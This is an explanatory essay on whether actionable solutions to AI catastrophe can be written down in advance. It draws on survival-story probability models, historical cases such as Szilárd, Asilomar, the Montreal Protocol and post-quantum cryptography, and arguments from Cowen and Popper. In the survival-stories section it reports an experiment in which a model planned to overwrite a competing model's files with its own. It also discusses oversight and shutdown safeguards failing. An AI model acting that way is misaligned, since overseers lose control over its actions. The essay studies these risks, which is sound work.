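# Can solutions to AI catastrophe be stated in advance?

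## What would count as an actionable solution to AI catastrophe?

An AI catastrophe is harm on the scale of human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or mass death, caused by advanced artificial intelligence (AI) or by people using it. None has happened, but enough researchers think one could that people who warn about it are regularly, and fairly, asked what specifically anyone should do. Some propose a ban or a treaty, some offer a year-by-year plan, and others say nobody can name the solution yet. They disagree partly about AI and, to a surprising degree, about what the word "solution" means.

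The feared catastrophes also vary. An AI system might pursue goals that nobody intended and obstruct people who try to stop it. A government, a terrorist group or an individual might use a powerful system to engineer a virus. Or people might hand so much of the economy and government to machines that humans lose their influence over years, with no single day on which the disaster happens. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts cases in which almost everyone dies by who intended the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, an AI system or nobody. In late 2026, many developers and forecasters think AI that can outperform top human experts at most intellectual work is only a few years away.

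An *actionable solution* is a proposal that specifies who should do what and when, and that would avert the catastrophe, or greatly reduce its probability, if carried out. "AI must never harm humanity" fails the first condition because it doesn't specify who should act or what they should do. A treaty with signatories, dates and inspectors would fail the second if one hidden data centre could still train the dangerous system. A worldwide halt might be an actionable solution even in a year when no government would agree to it, because the definition doesn't require anyone to be willing to act.

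A proposal is *stated in advance* if somebody wrote it down before the AI systems it concerns existed, and so before anyone could test it on them. A safety method that a company publishes six months before it trains its next model counts, even though the company may well have tried the method on weaker models first. People in this debate disagree about several main points, including how well success on weaker models predicts success on stronger ones.

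### How specific does a solution have to be?

Proposals for dealing with AI come at very different levels of detail.

| Step | An AI example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Advanced AI should stay under human control." | Who does anything, and what |
| Prohibition | "Nobody may train a system more capable than today's best." | Where exactly the line runs, and who enforces it |
| If-then commitment | "If a model can walk a novice through making a pathogen, we will not release it until our safeguards pass an outside test." | Whether the safeguards will exist in time |
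| Procedure for finding answers | "We will use each generation of AI to work out how to make the next one safe." | The answers |
| Roadmap | A list of open technical problems, with candidate methods for each | Which methods work, and what happens if none does |
| Complete plan | Named actors, dated steps, a check on each step and a fallback | Whether events follow the plan's forecasts |

Company safety frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments, and Plan A is an attempt at a complete plan.

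Solutions lower in the table are more detailed, but not necessarily more likely to succeed. A prohibition could prevent catastrophe without anyone solving a technical problem, provided the world enforced it, whereas a roadmap prevents nothing until someone finishes the work it describes. The procedure is the oddest entry because its proponents admit that they lack the answers and claim only to know how to get them. Accepting it as a solution therefore requires some trust in research that has not happened yet.

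A campaigner who says the solution is simple, "don't build it", and an engineer who says there is no solution may agree on all the facts. The campaigner means a prohibition, while the engineer means a working method for aligning superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task) so that it pursues the goals its developers or humanity intend. Similarly, a company can truthfully say that it has a plan for dangerous capabilities while its critics truthfully say that some of the plan's safeguards don't exist. Once the campaigner and the engineer see that they mean different things by "solution", they can argue about the substantive questions of whether the prohibition would hold and whether the method will arrive in time.

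### Four survival stories

Much of the literature on AI risk is about how humanity could be destroyed, but *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), describes how it might survive. The paper starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject at least one premise, and the paper describes two main ways of rejecting each.

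Humanity can survive if AI never becomes extremely powerful, either because the science stalls (a technical plateau) or because humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). If AI does become that powerful, humanity can survive because the systems have goals that keep them from destroying it (alignment), or because people reliably detect and disable the systems that would (oversight). A sceptic who dismisses stories of destruction as speculative then has to say which survival story they believe, and that story may be just as speculative.

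All four face obstacles. A stall is unlikely because money and talent keep pouring into AI, and Cappelen and colleagues add that millions of merely human-level systems running the economy and the weapons might be dangerous enough even if progress stalled. A ban has to hold among rivals who each stand to gain by breaking it. Its scope is also hard to set, because a ban on anything stronger than current systems would be fuzzy, and the clearer alternatives, such as banning machine learning altogether or outlawing programming languages, are drastic. Alignment has to cope with competition for resources between people and machines, and some test results are discouraging. Replying to their critics, Cappelen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model planned to overwrite a competing model's files with its own. Oversight depends on safeguards that sometimes fail, such as human overseers and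 shutdown switches.

The four stories work like slices of Swiss cheese stacked on top of one another, where one slice without a hole in the wrong place is enough. Humanity dies only if all four fail. With *t* for the chance that the science stalls, *c* for a successful ban, *a* for alignment and *o* for oversight, that gives

P(doom) = (1 − t) × (1 − c) × (1 − a) × (1 − o)

Each chance supposes that the earlier stories have already failed, so *o* is the chance that oversight works in a world with powerful, misaligned AI and no ban. That is why the multiplication is legitimate even though the four are obviously not independent. Cappelen and colleagues run the sum for five imaginary people:

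| | Science stalls | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

For the alignment fan, the sum is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. Small disagreements compound quickly. The strong optimist gives each story nine times the chance that the pessimist gives it, and the two end up 6,561 times apart on the chance of destruction. (The paper attaches that figure to the chance of survival by mistake; survival differs only about threefold, 99.99% against 34%. It also gives 24% as the lower end for someone who puts every story between 5% and 25%, where the arithmetic gives about 32%.)

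Cappelen and colleagues argue that the risk of destruction is hard to push below 5%. Someone who is 80% sure that a stall or a ban will keep AI from becoming extremely powerful must also be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work in the remaining cases, which is a lot of confidence to have in methods for systems nobody has built.

The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are guesses. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which splits the probability into four components of its own, concedes that there are no historical precedents or even close analogies from which to infer them. In a commentary on the survival stories, Leonard Dung objected that the list may be incomplete, in which case the method gives an upper bound on the danger. He gave the example of a world of many superhuman AIs in which the aligned ones restrain the others. Cappelen and colleagues accepted this as a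 fifth story and agreed about the upper bound in principle, but doubted that the overestimate was large. They compared their method to guessing whether a friend will miss a party by going through the usual excuses. That comparison is generous, because people know the usual excuses from experience and have no such experience of a civilisation surviving the arrival of superintelligence. Their paper also errs in the other direction by counting as survival a future in which AI systems hold political power but leave people free in their private lives, although permanent loss of human control is a catastrophe on the definition above.

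The taxonomy helps people decide what to do. Someone who expects the science to stall can leave extinction aside and work on milder harms such as misinformation. Someone who is counting on alignment has reason to fund alignment research. More surprisingly, they also have reason to treat AI systems well and perhaps grant them rights, since AI systems may come to compete with people who try to dominate them. Someone who is counting on oversight should fund tools that detect misaligned systems and shut them down.

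Cappelen and colleagues think that accidents are among the most plausible routes to a ban. They imagine a system in 2030 that could destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody interferes with AI development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Preventing an accident can therefore make a ban less likely. For those who are counting on a ban, they recommend "accident leveraging", which means working to ensure that an accident, if one comes, leads to a ban. In their reply to critics, they stress that this does not justify causing one. A regulator who cares most about oversight will want companies to obtain a licence before they release a model, while someone counting on a ban may prefer to hold companies liable afterwards, since liability prevents fewer accidents.

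Halving the chance that any one layer fails halves the total risk only if the other layers' chances of failure stay the same. In that case, raising the alignment fan's 50% chance that alignment succeeds to 75% would cut the risk from 21.6% to 10.8%. But a measure that strengthens oversight may weaken the prospects of a ban, so a programme that takes one sensible-sounding measure from each story could partly cancel itself out. Nobody knows by how much. Cappelen and colleagues say this effect is difficult to estimate, and that preventing a given accident may make almost no difference to the odds of a ban.

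Their pessimism about oversight also depends heavily on the time span. They want humanity to survive for a few thousand years, and small risks accumulate over that time. A hypothetical 0.1% chance of destruction each year leaves a 99% chance of surviving ten years but only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand. They similarly worry that if AI is used to make AI safe, safety will sometimes lag behind new capabilities, and that with enough of these dangerous periods, one will eventually be fatal. A proposal that kept the world safe for the next decade could count as an actionable solution for that decade even if it would fail over millennia.

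One working layer is enough in this picture, while Critch and Tsimerman point out that humanity must close all five of their pathways. Both can be right if a "working" layer is one that closes every pathway. A stall in the science would do so, because Cappelen and colleagues define it to exclude both AI that goes rogue and AI that terrorists could use to destroy humanity. Alignment might not, because a system that faithfully does what its owner wants would help an owner who wants to cause a plague. Gradual loss of influence is hard to address with an if-then commitment, because there is no obvious threshold to attach it to. Kate Vredenburgh, in an exchange with Cappelen and colleagues, observed that when a risk builds up slowly, no single development raises the chance of harm by much.

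*AI Survival Stories* covers different points on the scale of specificity. It contains several prohibitions, an if-then licensing scheme and a procedure (let AI improve AI safety). It also cites a roadmap, a report by other researchers that lists 18 foundational challenges in making language models safe. It contains no complete plan, so careful readers could disagree about whether it offers any solutions.

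### The "fog of the future"

*Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick, 2013) is an early attempt to treat the question as a research problem. It publishes emails between Sinick and Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that researches how to manage advanced AI. Muehlhauser wanted the strongest possible case against his own organisation's work. The exchange begins with a question from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who asked how people should act on the conclusion that AI might be unfriendly, given how little anyone knows about it. Aaronson's doubt rested on his expectation that AI would take several centuries to arrive. He said that if he gave real weight to its arriving within a few decades, his view of the most pressing tasks would almost certainly change.

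Muehlhauser pursued a broader version anyway. Even if AI might arrive in the second half of the century, how could anyone know this early what to do about it? A targeted action might have no lasting effect, fail to do what was intended, or backfire. If targeted actions usually fail in these ways, then MIRI's mathematical research was unlikely to help, and people would do better to prepare in general, for example by improving the institutions that make decisions. He asked Jonah Sinick to look for evidence in history. *Can we know what to do about AI?* (JonahS, 2013), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists cases from 1896 onwards in which people made predictions ten or more years ahead and acted on them.

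A commenter called Shmi named the objection the "fog of the future". Shmi argued that nobody could say with enough confidence whether any action would raise or lower the risk, and applied this to lobbying for regulation as much as to mathematics. Even a convincing argument that research would cut the odds of extinction from 10% to 1% would only "possibly" have changed Shmi's mind. Carl Shulman, another commenter, replied that this standard was absurdly high. Asteroid tracking had cost about $100 million and removed perhaps a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, and at that rate a nine-point reduction would be worth $9 trillion. Shulman's reply addresses the size of the benefit but does little to answer Shmi's doubt about the direction of the effect.

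Sinick told Shmi that his own position was close, but that he would revise it if he learned of a non-negligible chance of human-level AI within 20 years. Aaronson had named much the same condition. Expectations in late 2026 meet both conditions, so the objection can no longer rest on human-level AI being far off, though it can still rest on the systems being new and untested.

Shulman also argued that the ratio of successes to failures on Sinick's list is "almost meaningless", since many of the cases are known because somebody was prescient or had an impact. He thought the differences between the successes and the failures might still be instructive. Sinick thought "meaningless" was too strong and said he was not simply counting.

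MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013) drew no confident conclusions. Its most telling case is Svante Arrhenius, the chemist who worked out in 1896 how carbon dioxide warms the planet. He got the physics right, but he badly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels and expected the warming to do good. Anyone who had burned more coal because of his forecast would have done harm, so a correct prediction decades ahead is not enough for an actionable solution.

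Judging past predictions proved nearly as hard as predicting the future. Sinick at first dismissed *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of population and resources, partly because its authors were young and seemed to have overlooked that people can substitute one resource for another. Then he read most of the book, found a long discussion of substitution, and reversed his verdict. He also wrote that Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who had warned of mass unemployment from automation, barely changed his views as evidence came in. When a commenter on *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* asked what evidence he meant, Sinick no longer remembered and conceded that he might not have had good reasons. He never examined several promising cases, including asteroid defence and the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering.

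Another commenter suggested avoiding Shulman's problem by picking a field, searching a database with fixed keywords, and studying the first hundred long-term predictions that come up, whether or not people remember them. This would help with selection, but some forecasts would still be too vague to mark right or wrong. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reported this vagueness as one of the obstacles to reviewing old forecasts of ten years or more.

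## Has anyone prepared in advance for a new kind of disaster, and did it work?

Sinick never got round to studying the 1975 Asilomar conference. In 2015 Katja Grace, a researcher at MIRI, published long studies of the conference and of Leó Szilárd, a physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction more than a decade before the first atomic bomb and tried to keep the idea from Hitler. AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-term effects of AI, later searched for similar cases, using her two as the standard for comparison.

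### Twenty leads, half an hour each

AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) describes a search for prescient actions, which the researchers defined as efforts to address a severe and complex problem decades ahead, without broad concern among scientists, experience of similar problems, or feedback on whether the effort was working. Work on AI risk seemed to face all of these difficulties. AI Impacts wanted to know whether anyone had succeeded despite them and, if not, whether people had tried and failed or had never tried.

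The researchers collected leads by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a bounty. Rick Korzekwa then spent about 30 minutes on each of 20 leads and scored it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, which Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell had proposed in 2015. A high score means the case resembles the situation AI safety is thought to face, so a case with little feedback scores high on the feedback criterion.

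| Criterion | What earns a high mark | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Years in advance | People acted long before the threat arrived | 20 |
| Feedback | They had little chance to learn from mistakes | 10 |
| Complex prediction | The remedy depended on a complicated forecast | 5 |
| Novelty | No earlier threat had a remedy they could reuse | 3 |
| Severity | The threat mattered globally | 2 |
| Scientific concern | Few other scientists shared the worry | 2 |
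| Specificity | The remedy was useful only against this threat | 2 |

The composite score is a weighted average in which timing counts for nearly half and feedback for nearly a quarter. Korzekwa calculated the timing score with a formula that gives 2.75 for acting when the threat arrives, 7.1 for acting ten years ahead and 9.6 for acting twenty years ahead.

| Composite score | Cases |
|---|---|
| Above 7 | Szilárd (7.24), antibiotic resistance (7.11) |
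| 6 to 7 | Open Quantum Safe (6.80); the Nordic Gene Bank, preparation for geomagnetic storms, and Fukushima (6.74 each); Switzerland's wartime Alpine fortress (6.60); the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (6.14); banana disease (6.12); WIPP, a nuclear waste store (6.02) |
| 5 to 6 | *The Population Bomb* (5.99), the year 2000 computer bug (5.76), Asilomar (5.70), Cold War civil defence (5.29) |
| 4 to 5 | Preparations for a religious apocalypse (4.88), Hurricane Katrina (4.18), the Iran nuclear deal (4.18) |
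| Below 4 | The Moscow–Washington hotline (3.90), English reforms in the 1800s (3.89), Clair Patterson's campaign against leaded petrol (3.74), the missile gap (3.22) |

AI Impacts' text gives slightly lower figures for two of these, 5.6 for Asilomar and 3.0 for the missile gap. One lead, a 2006 conference on cryptography, has no score because 45 minutes of searching found too little about it. Eleven leads scored higher than Asilomar but none scored higher than Szilárd, and AI Impacts concluded that no case was clearly as prescient as his.

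These scores measure how hard the preparation was, not whether it worked. *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book about imminent mass famine, scores higher than Asilomar even though its predictions failed. The lowest scores went to people who reacted to a problem they already had, or thought they had, and whose main obstacles were political. AI Impacts thought the most promising cases for further study were antibiotic resistance and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, followed by Open Quantum Safe (a project to build encryption that quantum computers can't break), geomagnetic storms and the banana disease.

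The estimates could be far off, since each case got only half an hour. Korzekwa also gave each case a low and a high estimate, and the high one was on average 80% above the low one. More than half of the cases had a high estimate above Szilárd's 7.24, so more research could easily change the ranking.

Alexander Fleming warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant microbes. Charles Rammelkamp and Thelma Maxon had already described penicillin-resistant staphylococci from patients in 1942, and Fleming mentioned in the lecture that resistance had occasionally arisen in the body. AI Impacts wrongly dated the first documented resistant bacteria to more than 20 years after the lecture. Under the survey's formula, cutting a lead time from 20 years to none lowers a case's score by about three points, which would move antibiotic resistance from the top of the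 leads to near the bottom.

The choice of cases is another weakness. Friends and people seeking a bounty suggest cases they have already heard of, so Shulman's complaint about the 2013 list applies here too.

### Is feedback usually available?

The cases differed most from the usual picture of AI on feedback, where the average mark was 3.8 and none was above 7. Korzekwa kept finding feedback where he had expected little. People preparing New Orleans for a hurricane like Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes, and the Swiss could watch other countries fight and see which weapons and tactics worked against their likely enemies.

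AI Impacts offered two readings of this. One is that feedback may be abundant in most situations, including ones that look hopeless beforehand, so people preparing for advanced AI should expect some too. The other is that AI may really be unusual. The second reading rests on the argument that the first serious failure of a powerful enough system could not be undone, and a survey of hurricanes and fortresses can't settle whether that argument is right.

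The two readings also differ less than they seem to. The Swiss got feedback about tanks and artillery but never saw anyone attack their fortress. AI developers can similarly test a safety method on today's models without learning whether it will work on a much stronger one. In the survey, planners commonly got feedback on parts of a plan but often got none on the whole plan until the disaster came. It therefore helps to ask of each case what people had named beforehand, what they found along the way and how they learned whether they were right.

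### Szilárd's attempt to keep a secret

Szilárd fled Germany for England in 1933. He realised that if some element gave off two particles, such as neutrons, whenever one struck it, each reaction could set off two more and release enormous energy. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Weart's 1976 history *Scientists with a secret* recounts that in 1935 Szilárd wrote to the head of physics at Oxford, suggesting that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. He added that action would seem "premature" to many people until it was too late.

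By 1935, Szilárd had named a danger and said who should do what about it, but he had not found a nuclear reaction that worked. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian of nuclear secrecy explained that Szilárd's patent assumed a process nobody had observed. Szilárd planned to start his tests with iridium, 15 places away from uranium in the periodic table, and some of his schemes needed clusters of neutrons that aren't stable. Physicists who thought he was a crank had reasonable grounds. Wellerstein thinks the patent mainly helped by keeping Szilárd interested, so that when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in December 1938, he saw at once what it might mean.

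Szilárd, by then in New York, revived his plan. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

In March 1939 the Columbia physicists measured about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold the results back. Szilárd and his friends then cabled a detailed plan to Frédéric Joliot's team in France. Physicists would send their papers to journals to establish who had been first, the journals would delay printing, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Niels Bohr, leading British physicists and a group in Washington agreed to cooperate.

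Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to him to come from two refugees with loose ties to Columbia. Because of a mistaken press release, his team also believed that the important result was already public in America. They published in April, estimating that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the actual number is about 2.5), and scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

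Physicists revived the plan a year later. In early 1940 Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for building a reactor. Szilárd asked Fermi to keep the result secret. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague sided with Szilárd. German scientists had measured carbon wrongly, so they gave up on it and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. In June, after a paper from Berkeley revealed a step towards plutonium, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. Within a few weeks American physicists had stopped publishing sensitive results, without government involvement.

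It is less clear how much this achieved. Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI's *New report* (2015) on Grace's study says Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that project was so far behind for unrelated reasons that the delay may not have mattered. His best-known action, the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt that Einstein signed, probably mattered less. According to Wellerstein, the real push for an American bomb came from a British report in 1941.

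Even the survey's most prescient case involved plenty of feedback. Szilárd learned from experiments within weeks whether fission released spare neutrons, and he learned from Joliot's refusal that private appeals were not enough. The arrangement that held in 1940 had a committee chairman with official standing and the cooperation of the editors, and people took the danger more seriously because the German army was overrunning France. Szilárd also had time to recover from his failure in 1939, because nobody could have built a bomb from Joliot's paper for years.

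### Asilomar and the pause on genetic engineering

Biologists in the 1970s had far less warning than Szilárd but far more agreement. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) begins in 1972, when Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The natural next step was to put the new DNA into living bacteria, but Berg decided to stop after another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns. A year later, Herbert Boyer described a much easier method for combining DNA, which worked with any two organisms.

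In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists to suspend several types of experiment voluntarily, and everyone complied. The pause was partly meant to allow time for a conference, which took place at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The organisers included plenty of ordinary science because they thought discussing only the risks would bore people. The participants ended the pause and recommended safety rules for resuming the work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made these rules a condition of its funding, in guidelines that the Embryo Project Encyclopedia dates to 1976.

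Berg's committee had named in advance only a prohibition and a meeting to decide how to lift it. The precautions came later. Some were physical, such as safer laboratories, and some were biological. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* credits the conference with shaping both laboratory biosafety levels and the development of fail-safe organisms. The scientists had some earlier knowledge to build on, because a previous Asilomar meeting had dealt with the hazards of natural tumour viruses, and protective gloves and quarantine work much the same way against a new germ as against an old one.

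It is hard to say whether Asilomar worked. No engineered organism escaped from a laboratory and caused an epidemic, but that may be because the danger was always slight, as later evidence suggests. Grace notes that biologists already knew mutant organisms tended to be weak, and later learned that DNA often moves between species in nature. The NIH relaxed its rules as such information came in, and by 2015 the rules placed few constraints on the research. James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause, soon changed his mind and voted against the organisers' document at the conference.

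I would not call that a failure on the scientists' part, because they stopped work when the evidence of danger was speculative, then loosened the rules once they knew more. Paul Berg later named better general laboratory safety as one of the most important results, and laboratories would have benefited from that even if recombinant DNA had been harmless. But the organisers excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans from the agenda. The conference dealt with accidents among people who wanted to avoid them, so it offers little guidance on what to do about someone who intends harm.

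### The Montreal Protocol and the missing substitutes

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is a clearer success than anything in the AI Impacts survey, which did not score it. The treaty concerned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and cleaning solvents. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. They predicted this from chemistry, before anyone had measured any loss. In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe seasonal loss over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. Researchers were still arguing about its cause when diplomats signed the treaty in September 1987.

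The treaty required industrial countries to cut their consumption of the main CFCs to half the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s. Industry was more prepared for this in some products than in others. CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans, because other propellants were already on sale and the United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. For refrigerators and car air conditioners, chemists knew of promising compounds such as HFC-134a, but nobody produced them on a commercial scale, and companies still had to test them for toxicity and redesign equipment around them. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had shelved its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation began to look less likely. In 1986 it said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if there was a market for them. Electronics firms, which cleaned circuit boards with CFCs, expected particular difficulty,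 but within a few years they had found solvents made from citrus peel and ways of soldering that needed no cleaning.

So the negotiators set limits and dates while much of the technology was unfinished, which gave companies a reason to finish it. They also required expert reviews at least every four years from 1990, after which governments could tighten the schedule. Governments quickly did, agreeing in 1990 to end production of the main CFCs by 2000 and in 1992 to move the date for industrial countries to 1996. The experts also identified side effects. HFCs don't deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the treaty to cut them as well.

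The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging precedent for anyone who wants an AI treaty before the technical problems are solved, with two reservations. First, chemists in 1987 had already made considerable progress, because they had candidate substitutes and could test them in a laboratory. Second, ozone loss was gradual and measurable, so governments had time to discover that the original 50% cut was too weak and correct it. A United Nations-backed assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone over Antarctica would recover by about 2066. Governments might not get the chance to correct an AI treaty that was too weak.

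### A remedy for quantum computers meets a different threat

Among the cases on AI Impacts' list, encryption that can withstand quantum computers has changed the most since 2020. Much of the internet's security relies on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve them. Nobody was close to building such a machine, but cryptographers began to design replacements based on other mathematics, known as post-quantum cryptography. The US standards agency, NIST, opened a public contest for these replacements in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024.

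The threat was unusually well defined. Shor had described the attack step by step, so designers knew what they had to withstand decades before anyone could carry it out. They didn't know which of the new mathematical problems were really hard, but they had excellent feedback, because anyone with an ordinary computer could try to break a candidate. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke one called SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers at the company, a leading AI developer, used an AI model to find an attack that weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, before the scheme protected any production system. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that anyone can check a complete attack like this one by running the code and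 seeing whether it recovers the keys, although subtler speed-ups are harder to check.

Then a threat arrived that the designers had not been preparing for. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems to those standards, but now plan to do it in the first half of 2027.

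British officials had already confirmed the main points. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, for the news site The Record, that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms now in use. He saw no immediate threat to the public and said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic. He also said that organisations could no longer treat the deadlines for switching to it as optional on the grounds that quantum computers might never be built.

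Post-quantum cryptography was designed to protect against quantum computers, which a sceptic in 2020 could have called speculative. It proved useful against another threat because its designers had abandoned the old mathematics altogether, so it made little difference who or what eventually broke that mathematics. This weakens the choice Muehlhauser posed between targeted action and general preparation, since the cryptographers' targeted work protected against more than its target. AI Impacts rates a remedy's specificity by whether it is useful against only one threat, which may be impossible to judge correctly until other threats have appeared.

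Luck also played a part, because if AI models had found a practical attack on the new mathematics first, the switch would have made things worse. A separate result that Anthropic shared in November 2026 gives some reason to worry about this. It concerns lattices, the structures on which several of NIST's new standards depend. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by outside cryptographers, describes a quantum attack that would in theory weaken such systems much faster than expected as they are scaled up in a certain way. The attack is impractical against the current standards, since it would need far more than 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations. The cryptographers expect improvements, but they don't know whether these will ever threaten real systems.

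CIRG advised organisations to continue with the switch, to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and to build systems in which any one scheme can be replaced quickly. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) also treats the ability to change schemes as part of the move, and Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls agility the real measure of readiness. Agility prepares organisations for the possibility that the remedy is wrong, and it is cheaper to build in during a planned move than in an emergency.

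Even a remedy that works has to be installed in time. The NCSC's deadline for switching the most important British systems to the new encryption standards is still the end of 2030. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a US National Security Agency warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they have the means. Switching does not protect messages already recorded under the old standards.

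## If the future is this uncertain, can anyone tell which actions help?

Szilárd, the ozone negotiators and the cryptographers all wrote down useful measures before anyone knew enough to solve the whole problem. Some doubt that people worried about AI can do the same. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that nobody can foresee what a radically new technology will do, so nobody should put much weight on any particular catastrophe. A group of philosophers grant that a catastrophe may be coming, but question whether anyone can tell if a given action would make the world better or worse.

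### Tyler Cowen's case for going ahead

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, Cowen observes that almost every American alive today has lived through an unusual calm, with the United States dominant and no truly radical change in technology. He argues that AI is ending that calm and hardly anyone is ready. Nobody had any real idea what printing would bring when it began, or what fossil fuels would. The press helped to bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler and perhaps contributed to the religious wars of early modern Europe. Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press.

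He concludes that the right attitude is "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario for AI, including human extinction, is pretty unlikely. He also explains why people who think hard about AI so often end up frightened. Destruction is easy to describe, but describing how a transformed society would work takes a lot of detail, so the longer someone reasons about the future from scratch, the gloomier they get. This would happen whether or not the danger was real, so anyone who has reached a high estimate of the danger by reasoning alone should worry that the estimate is too high.

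Cowen rejects the obvious objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, because he thinks staying on the ground isn't an option. In his view, the calm is ending whatever anyone does about AI, so the question is whether people gain anything from the upheaval. AI offers cheap intelligence, help against other threats to humanity's existence, and perhaps a longer period of American dominance. He fears a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem if America waits, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation among governments that can't revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. He still wants people to work on alignment, as they would on improving any technology, and has funded some of that work through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

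Cowen weakens his argument by relying on forecasts of his own. He predicts that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, that AI can help with other existential risks, and that governments won't cooperate. These are claims about the medium term, which he says nobody is good at predicting, so to be consistent he should be as unsure of them as he is of the extinction scenarios. His comparison with the printing press is also skewed in AI's favour, because only people whose civilisation survived a technology can look back on it and approve.

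Cowen's remark about stasis is harder to dismiss. Anyone who proposes slowing AI down has to compare today's world with the one a slowdown would produce, including its rivals and wars, rather than with the calm of the 1990s. But some ways of leaving that calm may be much more dangerous than others, and he gives little reason to prefer a fast change to a careful one.

### What Karl Popper's argument rules out

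Karl Popper, whom Cowen mentions only in passing, gave the classic reason to think the future is unpredictable in principle. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that no scientific method can predict that growth, since anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. So nobody can predict history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the point with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. When a friend asks what a wheel is, he describes the rim, spokes and hub, and in doing so invents it.

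Popper still thought some predictions about society were possible, such as economists' predictions of what would happen under stated conditions. So whether his argument applies to AI depends on whether a solution requires new ideas. If aligning superintelligence takes an idea that nobody has had yet, nobody can write the method down today, and a critic who demands it is asking someone to invent it on the spot. If the necessary ideas already exist and researchers only have to combine and test them, Popper's argument doesn't rule out describing the method in advance. His argument can't establish which of these is the case.

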